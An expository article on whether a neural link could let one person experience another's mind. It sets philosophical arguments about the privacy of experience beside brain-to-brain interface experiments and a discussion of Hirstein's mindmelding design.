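# Mind-melding: could a neural link let one person experience another mind's experience?

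## The privacy of experience and three things a link could do

Mind-melding is the joining of two minds so that one experiences, or becomes directly aware of, what the other experiences. The word comes from the television series *Star Trek*, where characters meld minds by touch. The version that philosophers and neuroscientists discuss uses a neural link, which is hardware that carries signals from one human brain to another, or from a machine to a human brain. Whether such a link could join minds in this way depends partly on facts about brains and partly on what "experiencing what another person experiences" means, since the phrase can mean several things.

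Suppose Ada looks at a ripe tomato while a cable connects her brain to Ben's. Ada's brain is the source, meaning the brain or machine whose states the cable sends, and Ben's brain is the receiver. Ben is sitting in another room with his eyes closed, and nobody has told him about the tomato, but he says that he sees red. Even if he is sincere and the signals from Ada's brain made him say this, it is unclear what has happened to him.

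### Experiences and how to count them

An experience is a conscious state, one that feels some way to whoever has it. Nagel (1974), in *What is it like to be a bat?*, gave the best-known formula: an organism has conscious states if and only if there is something it is like to be that organism, "something it is like for the organism". Ada's seeing the tomato is an experience in this sense, but the narrowing of her pupils in bright light is not. The subject of an experience is whoever or whatever has it.

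"The same experience" is ambiguous in the way "the same car" is. Neighbours who each own a blue Volvo drive the same type of car, while a couple who share one Volvo drive the same particular car, or token. Similarly, an experience type is a kind of experience that many subjects can each have separately, and an experience token is one particular experience at one time. If Ada and Ben both look at the tomato without a cable, and their eyes and brains are alike, they have two tokens of one type. The harder question is whether a cable could let them share a single token.

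Whether two people could share one token experience depends on how we count token experiences. In *Phenomenal Unity*, Bayne (2010) proposes that two token experiences must differ in their subject, in their time, or in the property that makes them feel as they do. By this rule, Ada's experience of red and Ben's are two experiences if Ada and Ben are two subjects. Bayne calls the notion of a token experience elastic and allows that other ways of counting may suit other purposes. The main rival rule counts experiences by their underlying physical processes, so a single process might count as one experience however many people it served. Bayne objects that experiences are states of whole organisms, not of parts of brains, and that there are few worked-out accounts of which processes to count. Michael Tye, whom Bayne criticises, counts everything between one period of unconsciousness and the next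 as a single experience. On that count, Ada and Ben could perhaps share a whole day's consciousness, but not just the red of one tomato.

The unity of consciousness is the relation between experiences that someone has together, as parts of one total experience. In Bayne's example, a person has a headache while hearing a trumpet, and a larger experience contains both. When two people hear the same trumpet, no experience contains both hearings, so the hearings are not unified. Suppose that in the tomato case, Ada's fridge hums while she looks, and Ben's knee aches. Without the cable, Ada's experiences of the red and the hum are parts of one total experience, and Ben's ache is part of another.

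One more term, acquaintance, concerns how somebody knows an experience. In *Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Russell separated knowledge of things from knowledge of truths, and divided knowledge of things into knowledge by acquaintance and knowledge by description. We have acquaintance with "anything of which we are directly aware", in the definition that McGinn quotes in *Knowledge of Things*. Knowledge by description always rests on knowing some truths and is often inference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge by Acquaintance vs. Description*. Ada is acquainted with her experience of red. A friend whom she tells about the tomato knows that experience only by description. So does a neurologist who reads her brain scan, and who knows it as the experience that usually goes with this pattern of activity. Acquaintance with an experience, then, means knowing it by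 having it or by being directly aware of it. The "or" leaves open whether somebody could be directly aware of another person's experience.

### Three claims that go by the name of privacy

Philosophers have long called experience private, which a working mind-meld would seem to refute. The word "private" covers three claims, about knowledge (only I can know my experience directly), ownership (only I can have it) and perspective (it exists only from my point of view). These are easy to confuse, but one can be true while another is false. Nobody else can sneeze Ada's sneeze, for instance, but everyone in the room can hear it. So even if nobody else can have Ada's experience, it takes a further argument to show that nobody else can know it directly.

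A classic source for the claim about knowledge is Locke's *An essay concerning human understanding* (1689). Locke imagined that a violet produces in one man's mind the idea that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow, and sort flowers without a mistake. Nobody could ever find out, because "one man's mind could not pass into another man's body" to perceive the appearances there. Locke thought that people's ideas are mostly alike, and that the question was of little use.

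His reason, that minds cannot get into other people's bodies, seems to describe an obstacle that engineers might be able to remove. If a cable made Ben directly aware of Ada's experience of red, it would be false that only Ada can be directly aware of it. A neural link could therefore test this claim, at least in principle, and the philosopher William Hirstein argues that the right connection between two brains would refute it. From here on, "privacy" without qualification means the claim about knowledge, that only one subject can ever be directly aware of a given experience.

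Even this claim becomes untestable if someone uses "directly aware of" to mean "the one and only owner of", because then no cable could produce a counterexample. Wittgenstein suspected a similar move behind the sentence "only I can know whether I am really in pain". In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), he replied that the sentence is wrong if "know" has its normal use, since other people very often know when I am in pain. If it means that I know with a special certainty, he could find no sense in it, because "I know I am in pain" would add nothing to "I am in pain". He compared "Sensations are private" to "One plays patience by oneself". Patience is a card game whose rules allow only one player, so nobody had to discover this by observation.

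Frege states the claim about ownership most plainly in *Der Gedanke* (1918). He used "idea" for everything in the inner world except decisions, including sense impressions, feelings, moods and wishes. He held that an idea needs a bearer, since it seems absurd that a pain could exist with nobody having it, and that it has only one. Two people on a walk see the same meadow, but each has their own impression of green. Frege reasoned that an idea shared by two people would exist independently of each of them, and that no idea does. He also considered a case close to the cable, in which an idea vanishes from one consciousness at the same moment as an idea appears in another. He thought that watching this happen would not settle whether it was the same idea. For Frege, belonging to my consciousness is part of the essence of my idea, and that alone makes any idea of yours different from mine.

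Wittgenstein replied by asking which pains are "my pains", and what would make a pain the same one or a different one. We can say that this chair is not the one you saw yesterday but another exactly like it, because we have ways of telling a chair from its double. Nobody has supplied an equivalent for pains. Wittgenstein concluded that, so far as it makes sense to call my pain the same as another person's, we can both have the same pain. He added that two people might even feel pain in the same place, not just in corresponding places, perhaps if they were conjoined twins. He had once seen a man in a discussion strike himself on the breast and insist that another person surely can't have *this* pain, and Wittgenstein's answer was that stressing the word "this" does not define a criterion of identity.

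This reply leaves open whether Ada and Ben could share one token experience, but it shows that anyone who denies it needs a rule for counting experiences. The status of the ownership claim depends on that rule. If the subject is part of what makes an experience the one it is, as for Frege and in Bayne's three-part rule, exclusive ownership is true by definition and no wiring could make it false. If token experiences are counted by their underlying physical processes, exclusive ownership is a claim about brains, and a link that made two people share one process might well falsify it.

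The claim about perspective comes from Nagel, who held that every subjective phenomenon is essentially connected with a single point of view. By a point of view he meant a type that many individuals can take up, and he said explicitly that he was not talking about privacy to an individual. On his view, one person can know what another's experience is like if the two are similar enough. Nagel thought that the experience of someone deaf and blind from birth is inaccessible to most people, and that a bat's experience of sonar is even less accessible.

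His phrase has nevertheless caused confusion, and Sundström (2002), in *Nagel's Case Against Physicalism*, found three different ideas in it:

- It is essential to every experience that there is something it is like for its possessor to have it.
- For every type of experience, some radically different organism could not understand what having it is like.
- Nobody can observe a token experience from a third-person perspective.

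As Sundström points out, only the idea about observing tokens excludes two organisms' apprehending one and the same token.

A cable could do little to test most of these claims. Nagel's claim that an experience is like something for somebody is true by his definition of experience. His claim about radically different organisms can be tested only partly. If a cable ran from a bat to Ben and he came to know what sonar is like, Nagel could answer that the cable had made Ben similar enough to a bat to take up its point of view. The experiment would show how much similarity is enough, but it would not refute the claim. If a cable gave Ben Ada's experience from the inside, he would not be observing a token experience from the outside.

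### Rendering, sharing and merging

Three things might be happening when Ben reports red. In rendering, the receiver's brain turns the incoming signals into the receiver's own experience. In sharing, one token experience belongs to two subjects who remain distinct. In merging, the linked systems form one new subject, and the earlier subjects cease to exist separately.

| While the cable is on | Rendering | Sharing | Merging |
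|---|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Ada and Ben | Ada and Ben | One new subject |
| Token experiences of red | Two | One | One |
| The red that Ben's mouth reports | Ben's own | The one that Ada and Ben both have | The new subject's |
| The fridge's hum and the aching knee | Parts of two separate total experiences | Parts of two separate total experiences, with the red in both | Parts of one total experience, along with the red |

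Under rendering, the cable works like an unusual sense organ. Light from the tomato never reaches Ben's eyes, but signals reach his brain, which produces its own experience of red in response. That red may or may not be of the same type as Ada's, so Locke's puzzle about violets and marigolds arises again. Ada's experience remains as private as before, because Ben is acquainted only with his own red and knows hers only by description, as whatever caused his from the other end of the cable.

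Most people who imagine a mind-meld are probably imagining sharing. Ben has the very experience that Ada has, and he is still Ben, with an aching knee that Ada does not feel. If this happened, exclusive ownership and privacy would both be false. Privacy would fail without sharing if Ben were directly aware of Ada's experience of red but the experience were not his in any sense. Whether that is possible depends on whether someone can be directly aware of an experience without having it.

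Merging is not a counterexample to privacy, even though it sounds like the most complete success. While the cable is on, there is only one experience of red and one subject aware of it, who has two bodies. Frege considered a related case. He asked whether all his ideas could also be the contents of a wider consciousness, perhaps a divine one. He supposed that this could happen only if he were part of that being, and then wondered whether the ideas would really be his and whether he would be their bearer. He set the matter aside as beyond human knowledge. In merging as defined here, the answer to his last question is no, because neither Ada nor Ben remains as a separate bearer.

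### What Ben's words leave open

Ben said "I see red." Every word of that is compatible with all three outcomes.

"I" is the least helpful. As Frege observed, the same sentence containing "I" expresses different thoughts when different people say it, so a listener has to know who is speaking, which is what's in question here. The speaker is Ben under rendering and sharing, but under merging it is the new subject using Ben's mouth, and the words sound the same either way. Asking "Is that you, Ben?" would not settle much either, because a new subject with Ben's memories and habits of speech might well say yes.

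The word "red" is not much better. Ben learned it as everyone does, from tomatoes and fire engines, and he applies it when his state is like those he has had when looking at them. His using it now is evidence that his present state resembles his own earlier ones, but not that it resembles Ada's. Wittgenstein noted that if the essential thing about red is something private, some people might have one sensation of red and others a different one, and nobody could verify it. Daniel Dennett imagined checking with a cable much like Ada and Ben's, and asked how anybody would know that the plug was in the right way round.

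Even "see" is open to doubt. The signals might only convince Ben that something red is nearby, much as a text message from Ada would. He would then have knowledge by description and no experience of red, which is none of the three outcomes, though he might still say the same sentence. Asking him where in his visual field the red is, or whether it has a shape, could reveal this. But if he answers that it is round, a little left of centre and shiny on top, his answer doesn't show which of the three outcomes has occurred. He would describe a rendered tomato and a shared one in the same way, and a merged subject would give that description through either mouth.

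## How a receiving brain turns incoming signals into its own experience

Nobody has built the cable that joins Ada and Ben, but since 2013 several laboratories have linked brains in a much cruder way, with devices called brain-to-brain interfaces. A 2021 review, *Direct Communication Between Brains*, describes such a device as a combination of a brain-computer interface, which reads the sender's brain activity, and a computer-brain interface, which writes to the receiver's brain.

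A signal passes from one brain to the other in four steps. First, electrodes record activity in the source's brain, either from inside it or, in electroencephalography (EEG), from the scalp. Software then decodes the recording into an answer to a question the designers chose in advance, such as whether the person is imagining a hand movement. A computer transmits the answer, usually a single yes or no. Finally, a stimulator makes neurons in the receiver's brain fire, using either small currents through implanted electrodes or transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS). In TMS, a coil against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that induces currents in the cortex underneath.

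Most of what the source experienced is lost in decoding. If Ada's experience of seeing the tomato were sent through a link of this kind, the decoder might output "red: yes", and the link would transmit only that. Ben's experience would then depend on how the engineers choose to stimulate his brain.

### Linked rats

*A Brain-to-Brain Interface for Real-Time Sharing of Sensorimotor Information* (Pais-Vieira, Lebedev and colleagues, 2013) describes the first link between two animals' brains, made in pairs of rats. One rat, the encoder, pressed whichever of two levers had a light on above it, while electrodes recorded from its motor cortex. Software compared the number of nerve impulses with an average from earlier trials and converted the difference into a train of electrical pulses, which were delivered to the motor cortex of the second rat, the decoder. Both of the decoder's lights came on,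 so only the pulses indicated which lever to press. The decoder pressed the matching lever in 64% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, and its performance fell to chance when the experimenters unplugged the stimulation cable.

A second experiment used touch. The encoder felt with its whiskers whether a gap was narrow or wide. The decoder received pulses in its touch cortex, derived from activity in the encoder's touch cortex, and had to choose between two water ports. Decoders chose correctly 62% of the time and did just as well when the encoder was in Brazil and the decoder in North Carolina.

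The decoder rats had learned what the pulses meant before anyone linked their brains to another rat's. In the lever task, a train of 60 to 100 pulses meant the right lever and a single pulse meant the left. With these artificial signals, the decoders averaged 79% correct, better than in any session when they were linked to another rat. The link therefore delivered a cue that the rats already knew how to use, and a computer could deliver the same cue without an encoder rat.

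In a further, more suggestive test, the team moved bars against the whiskers of a lightly anaesthetised encoder, sent the resulting pulses to the decoder, and later moved the same bars against the decoder's own whiskers. The same groups of neurons in the decoder's touch cortex responded both times. Of the 44 small clusters of neurons compared, 28 fired differently depending on whether the gap at the encoder's whiskers was wide or narrow. If the decoder felt anything, it probably felt it at its own whiskers, because those neurons normally respond to touch there. But a rat cannot describe what it feels, and its neurons may respond differently to two stimuli without the rat feeling either.

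Pais-Vieira and colleagues concluded that each pair of rats formed a complex system, because both animals changed their behaviour once they worked together. Encoders in the lever task took about 20 seconds to respond instead of 15. The team argued that recordings of an encoder's brain activity could not have had this effect. That may be right, but the encoder also got extra water whenever its partner chose correctly, and any animal whose reward depends on a partner has reason to change its pace.

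### A twitch and a flash

Human receivers can at least say what they felt. The best-known human-to-human links use EEG and TMS, neither of which requires surgery. In *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (2014), Rao, Stocco and colleagues linked three pairs of men at the University of Washington. The sender watched a computer game in which he had to shoot down rockets and spare supply planes. He had no button, so he fired by imagining moving his right hand. This weakened a rhythm in his EEG, and software turned the change into a command. About a mile away, the receiver sat facing a blank wall, listening to music or an audiobook, with his hand on a touchpad. Each command triggered a TMS pulse over his motor cortex, which made his hand jerk upward and press the pad as it fell back.

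The three pairs shot down 83%, 25% and 37.5% of the rockets. They hit none in control blocks, where the experimenters turned the coil over so that the pulse no longer moved the hand. The pair that hit 25% did badly because its sender could not control his EEG reliably. The receivers' side worked almost perfectly throughout.

Stocco, Prat and colleagues (2015), in *Playing 20 Questions with the Mind*, noted that the receiver in this design had no experience of wanting to move. The sender imagined a movement and presumably wanted to save the city on his screen. The receiver's hand jumped, and he presumably felt it, much as a patient feels his leg kick when a doctor taps his knee.

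In *Conscious Brain-to-Brain Communication in Humans Using Non-Invasive Technologies*, Grau, Ginhoux and colleagues (2014) targeted the visual cortex, where a pulse can produce a phosphene, an impression of light that does not come through the eyes. The sender, in Thiruvananthapuram, India, imagined moving the hands to send a 1 and the feet to send a 0. Each digit went by email to Strasbourg, where a robot held a coil against the receiver's head. In one orientation the coil produced a phosphene low in the visual field, and when turned 90 degrees on the same spot it produced none. The receivers said aloud whether they had seen a light. They wore eye masks and earplugs so that they could not see or hear how the coil was positioned.

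The team used this method to send "hola" to one receiver and "ciao" to another. They encoded each word as 20 binary digits, made seven copies, and scrambled the resulting 140 digits. Errors affected 11% of the digits in the first transmission and 4% in the second, few enough for a majority vote among the seven copies to restore both words. At two digits a minute, each four-letter greeting took 70 minutes to send. The receivers could not have read the words from the flashes they saw, because the digits were unscrambled and the copies compared only afterwards.

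Grau and colleagues suggest the name "mind-to-mind" transmission because conscious activity took place at both ends, but the two conscious activities were quite different. For a 1, the sender imagined hands and the receiver saw a flash, while for a 0 the sender imagined feet and the receiver saw nothing. The flash was a code for part of the message, and was neither part of the sender's experience nor similar to it.

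Stocco and colleagues' question game, played by five pairs of people, had slightly more resemblance. One player, the respondent, knew the name of an object, such as a dog, and the other had to pick it out of eight by asking three yes-or-no questions. The respondent answered by looking at one of two flickering lights, each of which produced a rhythm at its own frequency in the EEG. A yes triggered a magnetic pulse strong enough to make the questioner see a phosphene, and a no triggered a weaker pulse that caused none. The players found the object in 72% of games. When a plastic spacer held the magnetic coil 20 millimetres from the scalp, they found it in 18%, close to the 12.5% expected from guessing. Multiplying the two players' separate accuracies gives about 88% for a single answer, but the players needed three correct answers in a row to find the object.

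In this game, both players saw a light when the answer was yes. When the answer was no, the respondent still looked at a flickering light, but the questioner saw nothing. The questioners' phosphenes were flashes, blobs or lines that differed from person to person. The limited similarity between the players' experiences came from the engineers' choice of visual signals at both ends, not from any thoughts the respondent had about dogs.

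*BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019) extended the design to three people. Two senders watched a falling block and the gap beneath it, as in the video game Tetris, while the receiver saw the block but not the gap. Each sender answered by EEG whether to rotate the block, and the receiver got two pulses, one from each sender, eight seconds apart. The receiver then chose, also by EEG, whether to rotate the block. The senders saw the result when the block was halfway down and could send a correction. Five groups of three got 81.25% of the blocks right on average, or 13 out of 16.

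The software also falsified one sender's answers in 10 of the 16 trials, which tested whether receivers could learn whom to trust. They did, and their decisions followed the reliable sender more closely as the session went on. Receivers needed on-screen prompts to remind them whose answer each pulse conveyed, because a flash from one sender looked like a flash from the other.

### How much a yes-or-no trial carries

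Guessing gives 50%, so 81.25% may sound like a good deal of communication. Information theory gives a lower figure. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If the link sometimes garbles the answer, some uncertainty remains after the answer arrives, and the information that got through is one bit minus that uncertainty. For a link that is right with probability p, the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy:

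H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With p = 0.8125, the two terms are 0.243 and 0.453, so H(p) is 0.696 and 1 − H(p) is about 0.30 bit per trial. A session of 16 trials carried about 4.9 bits, just enough in principle to identify one letter of the alphabet.

The calculation assumes that the two answers are equally likely, which is true here by design, since half of the blocks needed rotating. It also assumes that the group wrongly rotated a block as often as it wrongly left one alone, which can't be checked from the accuracy figure. If every error had been a failure to rotate, the same 81.25% accuracy would correspond to about 0.42 bit. When the answers are equally likely, an even split of errors gives the lowest possible figure for a given accuracy, so 0.30 bit is a cautious estimate.

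The estimate also applies to the whole group after two rounds, with one sender sabotaged, not to a single pulse. Jiang and colleagues directly measured the information each sender's decisions shared with the receiver's, based on how often they coincided, a method that requires neither assumption. They found 0.336 bits for the reliable senders and 0.051 bits for the sabotaged ones.

The same formula, with the same assumptions, puts the other links on one scale:

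| Link | One trial | Accuracy | Bits per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pais-Vieira and colleagues, lever task | One lever press | 64.3% | 0.06 |
| Pais-Vieira and colleagues, whisker task | One choice of port | 62.3% | 0.04 |
| Grau and colleagues, "hola" | One binary digit | 89% | 0.50 |
| Grau and colleagues, "ciao" | One binary digit | 96% | 0.76 |
| Jiang and colleagues | One block, two rounds | 81.25% | 0.30 |

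A spoken "yes" carries one bit in less than a second, and Stocco and colleagues accept that their players would probably have won every game if they had been allowed to talk.

If the senders answered at random, a receiver could still see a brilliant flash, even though it carried no information. So the number of bits sent doesn't measure the experience, but it does limit how much of the experience the link can explain. Suppose a single bit made Ben picture a ripe tomato, round and shiny on top. The roundness and the shine would have to come from Ben, just as a reader supplies most of what the word "tomato" brings to mind. If his picture resembled Ada's, that would be because they have similar brains and have seen similar tomatoes.

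### Links of 2025 and 2026

Newer links have better hardware, but they still deliver simple signals. In *High‐Precision, Low‐Threshold Neuromodulation With Ultraflexible Electrode Arrays for Brain‐to‐Brain Interfaces* (2025), one person's EEG steered two mice at once. The person could choose among eight commands, such as turning both mice left or turning one left and the other right, and electrodes in each mouse's motor cortex produced the turns. A choice among eight commands carries at most three bits of information.

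A 2025 human experiment sounds much closer to Ada and Ben. In *Cortically Interfaced Human Avatar Enables Remote Volitional Grasp and Shared Discriminative Touch*, a man with severe paralysis and electrodes in his brain controlled the hand of an able-bodied person. Software decoded his intention to move, and electrical stimulation of the other person's muscles closed the hand on an object. Stimulation of the man's touch cortex then signalled how firm the object was. Blindfolded, he distinguished objects of different firmness with 64% accuracy.

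The "shared" touch in the title refers to the shared use of a hand. The link read from and wrote to only the paralysed man's brain. The other person presumably felt the object too, through the nerves of their own fingers, but that feeling played no part in the signal, so the man would have received the same stimulation if the hand had been numb.

*From a surgeon's stroke to a third hemisphere* (2026) raises the possibility of connecting the brain implants of two people who have had strokes, as a kind of joint therapy, and describes this as fundamentally different from existing brain-to-brain links. So far this is only a proposal. A January 2026 review, *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, still presents the Strasbourg messages and *BrainNet* as the landmarks of human brain-to-brain communication. In June 2026, Bentley wrote in *Can your brain talk to others while asleep?*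 that computers can roughly work out imagined scenes from brain signals but that there is "no way to transfer these into another brain".

### What fixes how an input feels

In these experiments a pulse looked like a flash of light whether it stood for part of "hola", for "it is a mammal" or for "rotate the block", presumably because it went to the visual cortex. In the 1830s the physiologist Johannes Müller similarly inferred that the quality of a sensation depends on which nerve is active and not on what made it active. He inferred this because pressing on the eyeball makes people see light, and so does an electric current through the eye, while the same current applied to the ear makes them hear something.

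Electrical stimulation of the cortex mostly fits this pattern. When Giles Brindley and Walpole Lewin placed electrodes on the visual cortex of a blind woman in the 1960s, she saw small spots of white light. Electrodes in the somatosensory cortex, the area that serves touch, tend to produce tapping, buzzing or pressure in the part of the body that the stimulated patch normally serves, even in people who have lost most of the normal feeling there.

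According to UPMC's *Brain Stimulation Safely Restored Sense of Touch for Up to Decade* (2026), two universities have delivered 168 million pulses of brain stimulation to five people over a combined 27 years without a serious adverse event. UC Irvine (2026) reported a system in which a person walks in a robotic exoskeleton while stimulation of the sensory cortex produces artificial sensation in their own legs.

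A sensation depends on the pattern of stimulation as well as its place. People in the trial covered by Popular Science's *Brain-connected implants help paralyzed patients feel objects and shapes* felt edges, curves and movement across the hand when researchers used a new method of encoding touch. In *Conveying tactile object characteristics through customized intracortical microstimulation* (2025), three men with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) adjusted the stimulation of their own touch cortex until it felt right for a particular object. This kind of tuning made the sensations richer, but they remained sensations of touch.

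If Ben's cable worked like these devices, a signal to his visual cortex would make him see light whether Ada was looking at a tomato, eating one or had a toothache. To give him an experience like hers, the signal would have to reach the corresponding area of his brain in roughly the right pattern. This assumes that each brain area always produces its own kind of experience, whatever signal reaches it, and some evidence suggests that this is not so.

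### When the input changes the quality

Mriganka Sur's laboratory operated on newborn ferrets so that fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally relays signals from the ear to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed a map of the visual field and cells that responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in the visual cortex do.

In *Visual behaviour mediated by retinal projections directed to the auditory pathway* (2000), Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested how such animals respond to these signals. They rewired only one hemisphere and taught the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light. During training, only the normal hemisphere could register the lights. When the researchers then showed a light that only the rewired pathway could register, the ferrets went to the spout for lights.

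They behaved as if the activity in their auditory cortex was visual experience. The signal may only have resembled a light more than a sound in some useful respect, such as its position, without looking like anything to them. Still, if auditory cortex always produced experiences of sound, we would expect them to choose the other spout.

Sensory substitution, which uses one sense to deliver what another normally provides, gives evidence from people who can describe their experience. For *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969), Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues seated blind people in a chair with 400 vibrating points in its back. The points reproduced the picture from a television camera as a pattern on the skin. With practice, the users could recognise objects. Those who controlled the camera came to perceive the objects as out in front of them rather than as a pattern on their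 backs.

Whether this amounts to seeing is disputed. The philosopher Ned Block has argued that the users may have learned to perceive spatial layout through sensations that are still tactile. A person who feels a kerb through a cane also perceives something at a distance, but few would say that they see it. The change in where the objects seemed to be is well documented, but the users may still have been perceiving them by touch.

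Susan Hurley and Alva Noë (2003) sorted such cases by outcome in *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness*. In cortical dominance, an area that receives input from a new source keeps producing its usual kind of experience. In cortical deference, the experience changes to suit the new source. Phantom limbs are their example of dominance. After an arm is amputated, the cortex that served it loses its normal input and may start receiving signals from the face. Some amputees then feel a touch on the cheek both there and on the missing hand.

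People who became blind early in life and read Braille are an example of deference. Reading activates their visual cortex, yet they feel dots under their fingers and don't see flashes. In 1997, Leonardo Cohen and colleagues applied trains of magnetic pulses over the visual cortex of such readers. The pulses caused reading errors, and some readers reported missing dots or "phantom" ones. In the brain-to-brain experiment, a pulse over the visual cortex made the receivers in Strasbourg see light, but pulses over the same region can alter touch in someone whose visual cortex has long processed touch signals from the fingers.

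Hurley and Noë proposed that the quality of an experience depends on how the input changes as the subject acts, because they thought neither the cortical area nor the input explains both outcomes. When a rewired ferret turns its head, the signals from its eye shift as visual signals do, whichever part of the cortex receives them. An amputee cannot explore anything with a missing hand, so the signals from the face never become part of a new pattern of action and sensation, and the hand's cortical area keeps its old role.

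The proposal explains why control of the camera mattered in Bach-y-Rita's chair. It has more trouble explaining synaesthesia, which Hurley and Noë themselves discuss as a challenge. Some people see colours all their lives when they hear words, even though those colours, unlike the colours of objects, do not change with their movements. The rewired ferrets are also weaker evidence for the proposal than they seem. Surgeons operated on them at birth, so the rewiring could have changed the cortex itself, regardless of how the animals later moved their heads.

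On this account and most others, we should expect dominance from present human links. The receivers are adults whose visual cortex has processed vision for decades, a session lasts only an hour or two, and the receivers can't change the flashes through their own actions as they can change a view by moving their eyes. Deference might be possible if Ben had worn the cable since infancy and could use it to direct Ada's gaze. He might then have an experience of the same type as Ada's, even if the signals arrived somewhere unusual in his brain.

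That would still be rendering. Dominance and deference concern which type of experience an input produces in the receiving brain. They don't settle whether Ada and Ben would have one token experience or two. The ferret's auditory cortex began processing visual input, but any seeing it supported was that ferret's own.

### From one bit to a dense link

For the links that exist, rendering is the reasonable default. If coin flips replaced both senders in *BrainNet* and happened to produce the same sequence of answers, the receiver would see the same flashes, because the flashes depend only on each sender's yes or no. Sender and receiver also have two separate experiences under both of the main rules for counting experiences. The first rule ties a token experience to its subject, and sender and receiver are two people. The second ties it to its underlying physical process, and the process in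 the sender's brain causes a separate one in the receiver's brain over the internet.

Rao's experiment is a partial exception, but it doesn't come closer to sharing an experience. The pulse moved the receiver's hand, and what he felt probably came from his arm in the usual way. The link had produced no experience before that.

Extending this default to every possible link would be a mistake. About 200 million nerve fibres in the corpus callosum connect the two hemispheres of a human brain, carrying signals in both directions within a few hundredths of a second. *BrainNet* sent its receiver one pulse every eight seconds. Yet the fibres also work by making neurons at the far end fire. If rendering required only that signals cross a gap and the tissue on the other side respond with its own activity, each hemisphere of an intact brain would render the other's signals into a separate experience,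 which few people believe happens.

The two arguments for the default also become less secure as a link gets denser. A coin can replace a sender who only answers yes or no. But a stand-in for Ada on a dense two-way link would have to respond to Ben's signals almost instantly and much as her brain does, and it is not obvious that it would lack experience of its own, even if it were a machine. Counting processes also gets harder. It is easy when two brains are connected only by email, but with 200 million fibres between them, activity in each would depend from moment to moment on activity in the other, and any boundary between one process and the next might be arbitrary. No experiment so far comes near the density, speed or two-way traffic at which these problems would start to matter.

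How a link works may matter as well as its density. All of these links make the receiver's brain produce a new state in response to a signal. William Hirstein's surgical design would instead leave the representation of the tomato in Ada's sensory cortex and connect Ben's executive processes to it, so Ben's sensory cortex would not need to produce its own.

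## Connecting one person's executive processes to another's sensory cortex

Hirstein designed his link to answer an argument against materialism, the view that conscious states are physical states. Hirstein (2008), in *Mindmelding*, sets the argument out in three lines:

1. No physical states are private.
2. All conscious states are private.
3. Therefore, no conscious states are physical states.

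If Ada's experience of red were physical, it would be private by the second premise and not private by the first. The reasoning is valid, so a materialist has to reject a premise.

John Searle rejects the first. He thinks that some physical states, including conscious ones, are private, and that a conscious state cannot exist apart from its owner's awareness of it. If he is right, no link could let Ben experience Ada's red, because nothing could separate the red from her awareness of it. Hirstein, who trained under Searle, replies with Ockham's razor. As far as we know, every other physical state is open to many observers, and he thinks philosophers' failure to explain consciousness without an exceptional category is not a good enough reason to invent one.

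Daniel Dennett rejects the second premise. He holds that scientists can learn everything significant about Ada's conscious states by studying her brain and questioning her at length. Hirstein thinks this view gets rid of privacy by reducing what there is to know. A person's description of a dream, for example, leaves out much of the experience.

Colin McGinn thinks that human beings may be unable to solve the problem, as dogs are unable to understand calculus. Hirstein therefore classes him with those who say we will never know whether the premises are true. But Hirstein also quotes McGinn as writing that "consciousness is necessarily not perceptible", and that hoping to extend our senses to another person's experience is like hoping to get perceptions of colour by tinkering with touch. That sounds as if McGinn accepts the second premise. The question he thinks is beyond us is how private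 states could fit into the physical world.

Hirstein also rejects the second premise, but by trying to extend what people can know. He wants to describe a connection that would make Ben directly aware of Ada's experience.

Materialists can also question whether "private" means the same thing in both premises. The activity in Ada's brain might be public in the sense that surgeons can observe it from outside, and private in the sense that only she is aware of it from the inside. Neil Levy (2014), reviewing Hirstein's book *Mindmelding*, also doubts that much depends on the argument. He points out that privacy has played only a minor role in the case against materialism, and that Hirstein gives the better-known arguments little attention. So a working link would probably not settle the debate over materialism, but it would still refute the claim that mental states are private, which is reason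 enough to look at the design.

### A cable between colour areas

Hirstein's first proposal was simpler. In *Three Laws of Qualia*, Ramachandran and Hirstein (1997) imagine a scientist who knows everything about how brains process colour but has no cone cells in her eyes, so she sees only shades of grey. The colour areas of her brain are intact. She shows a man called X a complete diagram of what happens in his brain when he says "red", and he asks where the red is.

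Ramachandran and Hirstein argue that X's experience is lost when X translates nerve impulses into English. They propose bypassing language with a cable of neurons from X's V4, an area of the visual cortex that handles colour, to the same area in the scientist's brain. She might then say that she sees what X means.

If she does, this is rendering, because X's impulses have made her V4 active in a new way and her own brain has produced the experience of red. An engineer could record the impulses and play them into her V4 later, with X absent, and she would see the same colour. She would have learned what it is like to see red, or at least to see some colour, which no diagram could teach her. But she would know a type of experience, and X's own token of red would be as private as before.

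A footnote describes a version with only one person. Doctors would anaesthetise the corpus callosum at birth and show colours only to the right hemisphere. When the person was twenty-one, they would end the anaesthesia and see whether the left hemisphere began to experience the right one's colours. The same doubt applies, because the left hemisphere has its own colour areas.

Their other example is an electric fish that is as intelligent as a human and can sense electric fields. To find out what sensing them is like, a person would have the relevant part of the fish's brain grafted onto their own, with all its connections. This comes closer to Hirstein's later design. The tissue that produces the experience would be part of the link, so the receiver's brain would not need an electrical sense area.

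### The 2008 design

Hirstein's later link joins the two brains at a later stage of processing. He distinguishes representations in the cortex from the processes that use them. Perceptual representations, such as Ada's representation of the tomato, are mostly in the temporal and parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain. Executive processes, which are mostly in the prefrontal lobes, attend to representations, check and correct them, and use them to plan and act. People need these processes when habit is not enough, for example to stop a routine action or correct a mistake.

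Hirstein thinks that executive processes also produce the sense of being a self at a given moment. We tend to say "I" when they have been involved, as in "I decided" or "I stopped myself", and "it occurred to me" when they have not. He describes patients with damage to one executive area, the anterior cingulate, who lie awake without responding to anything. Those who recover report that they perceived what was going on and understood requests, but had no drive to act. These reports suggest that perception can survive the loss of will, but they don't show that it can occur without any executive processes, since the patients must have attended to the requests to understand and remember them.

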